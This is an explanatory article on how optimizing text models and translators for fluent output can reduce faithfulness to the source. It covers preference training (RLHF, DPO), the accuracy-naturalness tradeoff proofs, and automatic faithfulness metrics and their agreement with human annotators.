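# When optimizing for fluent output degrades faithfulness to the source

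## Fluency, faithfulness and how text models are trained

A good summary, translation or transcript reads well and accurately conveys its source, the original document or recording. Language models now do much of this work. Their output almost always reads well but is less reliably faithful to the source, and researchers disagree about how far these two facts are connected.

Suppose a town council publishes this notice:

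> The council's engineer said on Tuesday that the Mill Street bridge may reopen in May. Two of its four piers still need repair.

One system restates it for a newsletter as follows:

> Of the Mill Street bridge the reopening may be in May, said Tuesday the council's engineer, and of four piers two still need repair.

Another system produces this:

> The Mill Street bridge, closed since the winter floods, may reopen in May, the council's engineer said on Tuesday, though two of its four piers still need repair.

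The first version is clumsy, but everything in it comes from the notice. The second reads like the work of a competent reporter, but the floods in it are invented. An editor who saw both versions but not the notice would print the second. Does making a system more fluent make it less faithful to the source? And if developers train the system on the choices of such editors, do they reward plausible invention over awkward fidelity?

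### Terms

Fluency is how grammatical and smooth an output is to someone who has not seen the source. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark fluency errors, by which they meant only bad grammar and spelling mistakes. Translation researchers use a broader definition. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) describe a fluent translation as one that follows the norms of the target language and is easy for the recipient to process.

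Naturalness is a property of a whole set of outputs. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) call translations perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell them apart from text originally written in the target language. Even if each of thousands of sentences is acceptable, a critic might still recognize the set as translated by phrasing carried over from the source language.

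Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand the output, so it depends on the reader. A sentence about "remediation of two substructure elements" is fluent and easy for an engineer to understand, but it does not belong in a town newsletter. *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) describes one rating scheme that treats comprehensibility separately from fluency for much this reason.

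Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the output. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) apply a strict standard under which the document must support every part of a summary, though they allow paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. Translation researchers use the terms accuracy, adequacy or fidelity, which are slightly broader because they also require the translation to be complete. The ALPAC review of machine translation in the 1960s already considered "intelligibility" and "fidelity" separately, as Flamich and colleagues recount.

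Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, whatever the source contains. If winter floods really did close the Mill Street bridge, the smooth version is entirely true but still unfaithful, because nothing in the notice supports the claim about floods. If the council miscounted and three piers need repair, the clumsy version is faithful to the notice even though it repeats the council's false count.

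Real systems also produce output that is true but unfaithful to the source. Maynez and colleagues show a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London, which does not give the year of the election. One model's summary correctly added "2016", as did a human journalist's. (The same model also got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin".) Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable if they are true and make the summary better, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that they could improve a summary. Huidrom and Belz hold that truth in the world is irrelevant when the task is to render an input, and that only the input can justify the output's content.

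How much this disagreement matters depends on how often the additions are true. In the 2020 study, more than 90% of the details that models added from outside the document were wrong. Today's models have far more background knowledge, so that share is probably lower now. But mentioning the floods misleads a reader who wants to know what the council announced, even if the detail is true.

Most papers call unsupported content "hallucination", a word whose meaning has broadened. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it from translations unrelated to their source text, through summaries with unsupported details, to any fluent output that is factually wrong. In their example, a model is given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address.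 A summarization researcher might count that as a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose fixing a reference for each task and counting a claim as a hallucination only if it is false relative to that reference, with a third label, "unknown", for claims that nobody can evaluate. Under that scheme, the floods would count as a hallucination only if one also stipulates that the notice is a complete account. "Fabrication" is a plainer word for content that the source does not support, whether or not it is true.

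Researchers also call a model's stated reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the model's internal computation, but that sense of the word is not relevant here.

### Additions, omissions and alterations

An output can be unfaithful to its source by adding content, omitting content, or rendering content wrongly. Huidrom and Belz compared 15 schemes for marking errors of meaning, ten for machine translation and the rest for summaries and text generated from data, and found almost complete agreement on these three top-level categories.

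The floods are an addition. Additions are what most people have in mind when they talk about fabrication.

Leaving the piers out of the newsletter item would be an omission, which is an error in a translation but not necessarily in a summary, since summaries are supposed to leave things out. On the strict definition, an omission doesn't make an output unfaithful, because the source still supports every remaining word. But it can still mislead readers. Without the piers, a May reopening looks more likely than it is. Sometimes a sentence has to omit something to sound natural. Flamich and colleagues give the example of the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". An English speaker would write "My teacher is nice", which drops the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd.

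Alterations are harder to spot because the output covers the right topics in the right order. "Three of its four piers" changes a number. In an example invented by Liu and colleagues, a company that misses analysts' revenue expectations exceeds them in the summary. "Will reopen in May" drops a hedge, turning the engineer's guess into a promise.

Models often drop hedges when they paraphrase. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report that offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease, which could lead a clinician to treat it too early. The researchers then had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and counted how often the rewrite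 expressed more or less certainty than the original. The rates were highest, around 75%, for two models rewriting scientific findings as newspaper copy. Simplifying radiology sentences for patients gave rates between 12.5% and 27%. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because another language model did the judging and the human annotators who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another. The tendency towards certainty is harder to explain as noise, since random disagreement would shift the results in both directions.

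### From next-word prediction to preference training

A language model's training begins with next-word prediction. At each position in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model so that the token that actually came next gets more. The probability of a whole output *y* of *T* tokens, given a source *x*, is the product of these steps:

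$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*.

This objective makes models fluent almost automatically, because garbled sentences are rare in human writing, but it doesn't do the same for faithfulness. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, call the objective the fundamental reason that models fabricate. Maynez and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful", which seems more accurate. The objective does include the source, and a model that ignored it would predict summaries badly. But the objective doesn't weight words by importance, so a model is penalized as much for giving a low probability to the right surname as for giving the same low probability to a harmless adjective.

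A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text by choosing each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Choi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the randomness of sampling makes summaries less faithful. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding distorted certainty more, so a decoding rule that reduces one kind of error may increase another.

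A model trained only to predict the next word mostly continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a model that may follow "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to example outputs, such as good summaries paired with their documents, so the model learns to imitate their habits as well as their format. The dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied pairs 226,711 BBC articles with their introductory sentences, written by journalists, which often contain true details that appear nowhere in the rest of the article. A model that imitates these sentences learns to add similar details without having the journalist's knowledge.

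Imitation shows a model what to produce and never what to avoid. Preference training supplies both. Developers collect pairs of outputs for the same input, and a person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of each pair. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

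$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the smooth bridge sentence scores one point above the clumsy one, the formula predicts that people choose it about 73% of the time. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal.

Nobody observes these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is normally a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs. Relying on a single number can weaken faithfulness because it combines grammar, tone, length and support in the source, in whatever proportions the choices imply. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave faithfulness errors rather little weight in their overall ratings.

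Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then optimizes the language model against the reward model. The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often one called PPO, makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

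where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, usually the product of SFT. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows as the model's probabilities move away from the starting model's, and it is there because the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for outputs like the ones it has seen.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either bridge sentence and the reward model scores the smooth one a point higher, the best solution with $\beta = 1$ makes the smooth sentence about 2.7 times as likely as the clumsy one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times as likely. The penalty also keeps the model close to its own earlier behavior and isn't directly connected to the source, so if the starting model already fabricates, the penalty helps preserve the fabrication.

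Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve the RLHF problem on paper and then run the solution backwards, so that the score of an output becomes a function of how much more probable the model makes it than the starting model did. Substituting this into Bradley-Terry gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one:

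$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The same arithmetic favors whichever sentence the editor picked, whether that is the one with the floods or the clumsy, faithful one. The mathematics of RLHF and DPO does not itself favor fabrication, so any bias towards it must come from the editor's choices, from the reward model's errors in learning them, or from the model that training started with.

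Preference training is now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and further rounds of SFT. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, though he rejects the idea that post-training as a whole is superficial. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their full recipes, so it is hard to attribute a finished product's behavior to any one stage.

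The question about the bridge is therefore two questions. The first is whether optimizing for fluency by any method reduces faithfulness, which applies to a human translator as much as to a model. The second is whether preference training causes the loss. Fabrication also occurs without preference training. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries from systems that had learned from example summaries, with no preference training. A high rate of fabrication in a model trained with RLHF or DPO is therefore weak evidence that preference training is the cause. Better evidence would come from comparing the same model before and after preference training, or from repeating the same training with different pairs.

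## The mathematical case for a tradeoff

Flamich and colleagues argue that a translation system, whatever its design, can almost never be both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural. "Natural" again describes the translations as a set. Their proof adapts an older result about restoring damaged photographs.

### Restoring images

Suppose a photograph of a car is so blurred that the last digit on the license plate could be a 3 or an 8. An algorithm that minimizes the expected squared difference between its output and the original will average the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The result is a gray smudge that doesn't look like a real digit. An algorithm that has to produce a realistic picture must draw one digit or the other, and it will sometimes draw the wrong one.

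Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict does not depend on squared error. They measured realism by the distance between two distributions, that of the algorithm's outputs and that of natural images. One such distance, total variation, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1 and has a handy interpretation. If a judge sees one image, equally likely to be real or restored, the best possible judge guesses correctly with probability

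$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

At a distance of 0 the judge might as well toss a coin.

Changing the penalty changes how the output is unrealistic. If only an exact match counts as correct, the best strategy is to pick the most probable original. Blau and Michaeli tested this strategy on noisy images of handwritten digits, with some blank images mixed in. As the noise increased, it restored more of the digits as blanks.

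Their general theorem holds for any measure of error and nearly any distance between distributions. As more error is allowed, the best attainable realism improves or stays the same. The tradeoff is steepest at the two extremes, where a small gain in either accuracy or realism requires a large loss in the other. When they plotted 16 algorithms for enlarging images, none fell in the region of low error and high realism. Among the algorithms near that empty region, those with better realism had more error. Further away, accuracy and realism could improve together.

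They also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest achievable squared error. An algorithm can reach perfect realism by drawing at random from all the originals that would explain the damaged picture, in proportion to their probability. The true original is itself one such draw, so it and the output deviate independently from the average. The output's error includes both deviations, while the smudge's error includes only the original's.

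With squared error and a distance called Wasserstein-2, there is even an exact formula for the curve, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) still uses:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

Here $D^*$ is the smallest achievable error, $P^*$ is the distance between the outputs with that error and real images, and $P$ is the largest distance allowed. Closing the first half of the gap in realism causes a quarter of the total increase in error, and the second half causes the rest.

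### From images to translations

Translation is not restoration, because the input and the output are in different languages. Flamich and colleagues therefore start from a function $\Delta(x, y^r, y^c)$ that measures how far a candidate translation $y^c$ departs in meaning from the source $x$ and a reference translation $y^r$. The accuracy of a system $Q$ is the negative of its average departure:

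$$\mathrm{Acc}(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x, y^r, y^c)\big]$$

To define naturalness, they pool everything the system would write across all sources into one distribution, $Q_y$, and compare it with $R_y$, the distribution of text originally written in the target language:

$$\mathrm{Nat}(Q) = -D(Q_y, R_y)$$

Zero is perfect, and anything less natural is negative. The curve of interest is the best accuracy that any system could achieve with a naturalness of at least *N*:

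$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\; \mathrm{Acc}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Nat}(Q) \ge N$$

Perfect naturalness is easy to achieve by itself, since a "translator" could ignore its source and print a random sentence from an English newspaper. The most accurate system would also be perfectly natural only if its pooled output had exactly the same distribution as native text, $R_y$. Flamich and colleagues insist that $R_y$ must not depend on the source language, since otherwise natural English would mean one thing in translations from German and another in translations from Japanese. Once $R_y$ is fixed independently, an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. The rest of the argument depends on this step, which is plausible but not proven.

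The theorem describes the shape of the curve. *A(N)* never rises as the naturalness requirement increases, because a stricter requirement only removes systems from consideration, and the best of the remaining systems cannot beat the best of the full set.

*A(N)* is also concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points, as long as the distance *D* is convex (total variation and most other common choices are). If a coin flip decides which of two systems on the curve translates each sentence, the mixture's accuracy is the average of their accuracies. Its distance from native text is at most the average of their distances, because *D* is convex. The mixture therefore lies on or above the line between the two systems, and the best system does at least as well as the mixture.

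If no system with the highest possible accuracy is perfectly natural, the curve has to fall somewhere before *N* = 0. Because it is concave, it then keeps falling and never becomes less steep. A system therefore loses the most accuracy in the last steps towards perfect naturalness, and the most naturalness in the last gains in accuracy.

### A teacher and a pronoun

The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" from the previous section illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose that a German text gives the sex of every teacher it mentions, while native English writers specify it in 2% of mentions (an invented figure), as in "my female teacher". A system specifies it in a share *m* of mentions and otherwise writes exactly like a native. Its accuracy, measured as the share of mentions that preserve the teacher's sex, is *m*. For *m* above 0.02, the total variation distance between its output and native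 English is *m* − 0.02.

| Mentions that keep the teacher's sex | Distance from native English | Best judge's success rate on one mention |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.08 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 74% |
| 100% | 0.98 | 99% |

The curve is $A(N) = 0.02 - N$ for *N* between −0.98 and 0, so every extra percentage point of preserved information lowers naturalness by 0.01. The curve is linear because every mention counts equally.

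Now suppose that the teacher's sex matters to the reader in only 10% of mentions, and that accuracy counts only those. A translator who specifies it in exactly those cases scores 100% at a distance of 0.08, where even the best judge barely beats a coin toss. Perfect naturalness would let the translator specify it in only 2% of all mentions, and accuracy would drop to 20%. The curve is therefore flat for most of its length and falls steeply only near perfect naturalness.

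In the reverse case, a fluent system has to invent information. The Finnish pronoun "hän" means both "he" and "she". Suppose a Finnish text never reveals the sex of the doctors it describes, and that native English writers refer to an individual doctor as "they" 5% of the time and as "he" or "she" otherwise (again, invented numbers). A system that always writes "they" adds nothing to the source but is at a distance of at least 0.95 from native English. A perfectly natural system has to write "he" or "she" in 95% of cases with no basis in the source, so even its correct guesses are made up. To match native text fully, it also has to choose pronouns in the same pattern as native writers, so if they nearly always call nurses "she", the system must do the same.

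In the German teacher example, the natural-sounding translation leaves out a fact from the source, while in the Finnish doctor example it adds one that the source doesn't contain. The theorem treats both as departures from the source's meaning and does not distinguish between them, so it is not specifically about fabrication.

Work on images comes closer. In the pronoun example, "they" resembles the gray smudge because it leaves the gap visible. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that fill such gaps with realistic detail. They required the outputs to be realistic for each damaged picture separately, whereas Blau and Michaeli had looked only at the outputs as a whole. They then measured how unpredictable an algorithm's errors are to someone who has seen the damaged picture. Perfect realism makes this uncertainty at least twice as large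 as that left by the damage itself. Among the algorithms they compared for filling in missing parts of images, the more realistic ones also invented more. The factor of two relies on errors that vary continuously, like the brightness of a pixel, and has no direct counterpart for pronouns.

### Tests on translation systems

Nobody can compute *A(N)* for real translation, since that would mean searching through every possible system. Flamich and colleagues approximated it for English to German with test sentences from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual machine translation competition. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote 1,024 candidate translations of each sentence. The researchers scored accuracy in two ways: with chrF, which counts the character sequences a candidate shares with a reference translation, and with COMET, a neural model trained to predict human ratings. For naturalness they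 used the average log-probability per token under Gemma 2, a small language model. They then chose, for each sentence, the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{accuracy} + \beta \times \text{log-probability per token}$$

and repeated this for values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 10,000.

With both accuracy scores, the chosen translations traced a falling, concave curve, which Flamich and colleagues take as verification of their theory. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because choosing the candidates that maximize a weighted sum of any two scores gives such a curve unless the same candidates score highest on both. Replacing accuracy with the number of commas would give the same shape. The experiment does show that the most accurate candidates often differ from the most predictable ones, but that is unsurprising with 1,024 candidates per sentence.

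The position of the curve is also uncertain. Flamich and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates what a real system could achieve, because they picked the best candidate for each sentence before averaging. They add that log-probability is an imperfect proxy for distance from native text, since it gives monotonous output better scores.

Flamich and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with two candidate German translations of "I've wanted to fly since I was a child," taken from different parts of the curve. "Seit meiner Kindheit träume ich vom Fliegen" changes "wanted" to "dream," and "Ich wollte schon als Kind fliegen" keeps "wanted" but no longer makes clear that the wish has lasted. Most readers would accept either one. A measurable tradeoff between scores can consist largely of differences this small.

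Real systems are a better test. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024) describes a competition covering 11 language pairs, to which the organizers added translations from eight large language models and four online services. For English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, expert annotators had marked and classified individual errors. Flamich and colleagues counted additions, omissions and mistranslations against accuracy, and errors such as bad grammar and awkward style against fluency. Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but among the best, more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly in English to German and Japanese to Chinese.

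The system from Unbabel, a translation company, led the automatic rankings, but human evaluators judged other systems to be better. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to its developers having optimized it for COMET, an automatic metric. Its accuracy was strong, but its fluency suffered. If they are right, this is a real example of the tradeoff, but of optimizing for accuracy at the expense of fluency rather than of fluency causing fabrication.

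Looking only at the best systems would also make accuracy and fluency appear to trade off even if they were unrelated. Flamich and colleagues highlight as best the systems that no rival beats on both measures. Of any two such systems, the more accurate must be the less fluent, since otherwise it would beat the other on both.

Counting all pairs of systems avoids this problem. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) does this for five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. Rankings by accuracy and by fluency disagreed on 26% to 33% of pairs. For English to German in 2024, the more accurate system was the less fluent one in 38 of 136 pairs. Shayegh and colleagues consider this a significant tradeoff, and it is one for anyone trying to rank systems with a single score. But the more accurate system was usually also the more fluent one, and some of the disagreements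 are probably noise between systems with nearly equal scores.

The results also depend on which systems are compared. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, accept the proof but describe the WMT systems as a small, filtered sample whose makeup changes heavily between years and language pairs. In the data they analyzed for English to German, the variance of accuracy scores was about five times that of fluency scores in 2023, but only about twice in 2024. A pattern among a few leading systems in one year may therefore reflect the selection of systems more than the limits of translation.

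### How far the proof reaches

The proof is about naturalness and does not establish a tradeoff between accuracy and fluency. It does not imply that a translator must add winter floods to a notice about a bridge. Flamich and colleagues state that their theory has no notion of naturalness for a single sentence, and that many translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent. The conflict appears only when the whole body of output has to pass for native text. Most people who use translations don't need that. They need sentences that are grammatical and easy to follow. "My female teacher is nice" meets that standard, though it is a little stiff, and a good translator can often write "my teacher" and use "she" in the next sentence to show the teacher's gender.

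The definition of naturalness above also covers subject matter. German newspapers mention the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, more often than English-language newspapers do. An accurate translation of a year of German news will therefore mention it too often to pass for a year of native English news, however idiomatic the prose. The definition counts this as less natural, so a system could improve its score by changing the setting of some stories from the Bundestag to the British Parliament. Part of the guaranteed conflict therefore comes from subject matter, which is not what people usually mean when they say a translation sounds natural.

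One could fix this by choosing native text on the same subjects, and Flamich and colleagues let the practitioner choose $R_y$ and vary it by domain. But the more closely the native text matches the sources, the more it depends on them, and the argument that a conflict is nearly inevitable assumes the two are independent. If $R_y$ could be whatever the most accurate system produces, the conflict would disappear by definition.

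They also prove a variant that does not assume independence and uses existing human translations as the standard of naturalness. Whenever a source allows more than one translation, no measure of accuracy can guarantee that the most accurate system's output matches the distribution of human translations. Even if the two match for one collection of texts, an arbitrarily small change to the collection can break the match. This rules out a universal guarantee that accuracy and naturalness are compatible, but does not show that they conflict in any particular case.

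Neither version shows how much accuracy is lost for a gain in fluency. Flamich and colleagues expect the loss to be mild between closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan and larger between German and Japanese, but they did not test those pairs. They found that neural accuracy scores kept rising with fluency for longer than chrF-style scores did, which suggests a milder tradeoff, so the loss depends partly on the accuracy metric. The guarantee for images that the error will at most double applies to squared error, and Flamich and colleagues offer no equivalent for errors in meaning.

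Summarization also remains open. In a 2025 talk, Flamich and colleagues list it as a direction for future work, in a setting that adds a third quantity, the amount of information the output may carry. The two-part theorem would extend easily to summarization because it uses almost nothing specific to translation. The difficulty is deciding what accuracy means for a summary, which is supposed to leave things out.

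The proof's most important limit for preference training is that *A(N)* describes the best systems that could exist. A system below the curve can improve in naturalness, accuracy or both without getting worse at either. Since nobody knows where the true curve lies, we cannot use the proof to predict what a given round of training will do. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2025) describes a system for translating English literature into Dutch, trained with rewards for both naturalness and preserved content. Its best version used a richer vocabulary and read more like human writing, with no loss of accuracy.

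## How faithfulness is measured and what the measures miss

To find out whether a round of training made a system less faithful, researchers have to compare its outputs from before and after the training with their sources. Doing this by hand for thousands of outputs is slow and expensive, so most experiments use automatic metrics. The metrics differ in how they divide the text and combine the results, and these choices affect which errors they miss.

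### Metrics for summaries

An entailment model estimates the probability that one passage follows from another. Most such models learn from pairs of single sentences and do badly on whole documents. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

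Their solution was to split both texts into sentences and run the model on every pair. For the same example, this gives:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

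The simpler version of SummaC averages the bottom row, which gives a score of 0.67. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the probabilities in each column, with weights learned from examples. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of human labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a metric accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%.

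AlignScore, a widely used successor, cuts the source into larger chunks of about 350 tokens and scores every output sentence against every chunk. It then averages the best scores for each sentence (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*).

A sentence can be partly right, so some metrics divide it further. *FActScore* (2023) splits an output into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and computes the share that the source supports:

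$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the set of facts in output *y*, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the source. A language model usually does both the splitting and the checking. The smooth sentence about the Mill Street bridge might split like this:

| Atomic fact | Does the notice support it? |
|---|---|
| The bridge may reopen in May. | Yes |
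| The council's engineer said so. | Yes |
| The engineer said so on Tuesday. | Yes |
| The bridge has four piers. | Yes |
| Two of the piers still need repair. | Yes |
| The bridge is closed. | Yes, by implication |
| It has been closed since the winter. | No |
| There were floods in the winter. | No |

The smooth version scores 6 out of 8, or 75%, while the clumsy version scores 100%. But if the splitter had kept "closed since the winter floods" as a single fact, the same smooth text would have scored 5 out of 6, or 83%.

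*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the method's assumptions, including that whether the source supports a fact is never debatable and that all facts matter equally. Both are doubtful in the bridge example. The notice never states that the bridge is closed, and a reader probably cares more about why it closed than about which day the engineer spoke. The formula also ignores omissions. A newsletter item consisting only of "The bridge has four piers" would score 100%.

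Question-answering metrics test the same content indirectly. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), one model writes questions about the summary, another answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and the metric compares the answers. For the bridge, a question might be "Since when has the bridge been closed?" The answer in the newsletter is "the winter floods", but the notice contains no answer. On one set of news summaries, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, against 0.18 for a metric that counts shared word pairs. QuestEval, another question-answering metric, also generates questions from the source, so it can detect omissions.

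The newest approach is to give a large language model the source and the output and ask whether the output is faithful. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to explain their reasoning and then copy out the first unsupported phrase they found, or write "none". If a model copied out a phrase, it was counted as judging the output unfaithful.

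### Metrics for translations

Translation researchers mostly train models to predict human ratings. COMET reads the source, the translation and a human reference translation. COMET-KIWI, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CometKiwi*, does without the reference. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes how it works. A multilingual language model turns the source and the translation into two lists of numbers, *s* and *h*, and the metric combines them:

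$$\mathbf{x} = [\,h;\; s;\; |h - s|;\; h \odot s\,]$$

The last two parts are the differences and products of corresponding numbers, which help show how closely the two texts match. A small network trained on human ratings then turns **x** into a score. Like a reward model, it reduces accuracy and fluency to one number.

Researchers usually judge these metrics against Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the human method behind the WMT error annotations in the previous section. Annotators give each error a category and a severity. A common version deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A translation of the bridge notice with the wrong number of piers and one awkward phrase might lose five points for accuracy and one for fluency.

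*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied MQM to more than 100,000 segments, using professional translators who could see the full documents. Crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the translators' ratings, which casts doubt on earlier conclusions drawn from crowd ratings. Experts also disagree. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise annotator agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is still higher than agreement under simpler rating methods.

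### Agreement with human labels

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared detectors with human labels on four datasets of summaries. These are some of their balanced accuracies when each detector judged a whole summary at once, with the prompt that worked best on average for the two large language models:

| Detector | Average of four datasets | FaithBench only |
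|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 58.3% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 62.5% |

MiniCheck is a smaller model trained specifically to check claims against documents. AlignScore did better, averaging 65.2%, when another model first split the summaries into claims.

The FaithBench figures make detectors look worse than they usually are. *FaithBench* (2024) deliberately uses difficult cases, on which existing detectors often disagreed. Tamber and colleagues raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on this dataset to 84% by showing it nine other human-annotated summaries of the same article. This method is useful for ranking new models on articles that already have annotated summaries, but not for checking summaries of other articles.

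Newer models come closer to human labels. Atasoy and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched those labels in 86% to 89% of cases on two datasets. These accuracies are not adjusted for the balance of faithful and unfaithful summaries, and a detector that passed every summary in the larger dataset would have scored about 82%. The rates of 86% and 88% on the smaller dataset are more impressive because it has roughly equal numbers of each. Judges built on today's best models are probably better still.

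Many of the remaining disagreements between models and human annotators may be errors in the human labels. Atasoy and colleagues had two reviewers re-examine 141 disputed summaries. In 44 cases, both models found unsupported content in a summary that the original annotators had passed, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. In another 40, both models passed a summary that the annotators had marked as unfaithful, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 27. The reviewers were two of the researchers and could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

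Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest why annotators pass such summaries. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But annotators often give a single verdict on the whole text and may pass it if most of it is right. The researchers had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the average and lowest scores with human verdicts. The average correlated better with those verdicts for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on two others.

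They also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that humans had passed, and a manual review confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Choosing a metric by its agreement with annotators therefore favors one that overlooks the same isolated errors they do over a stricter one.

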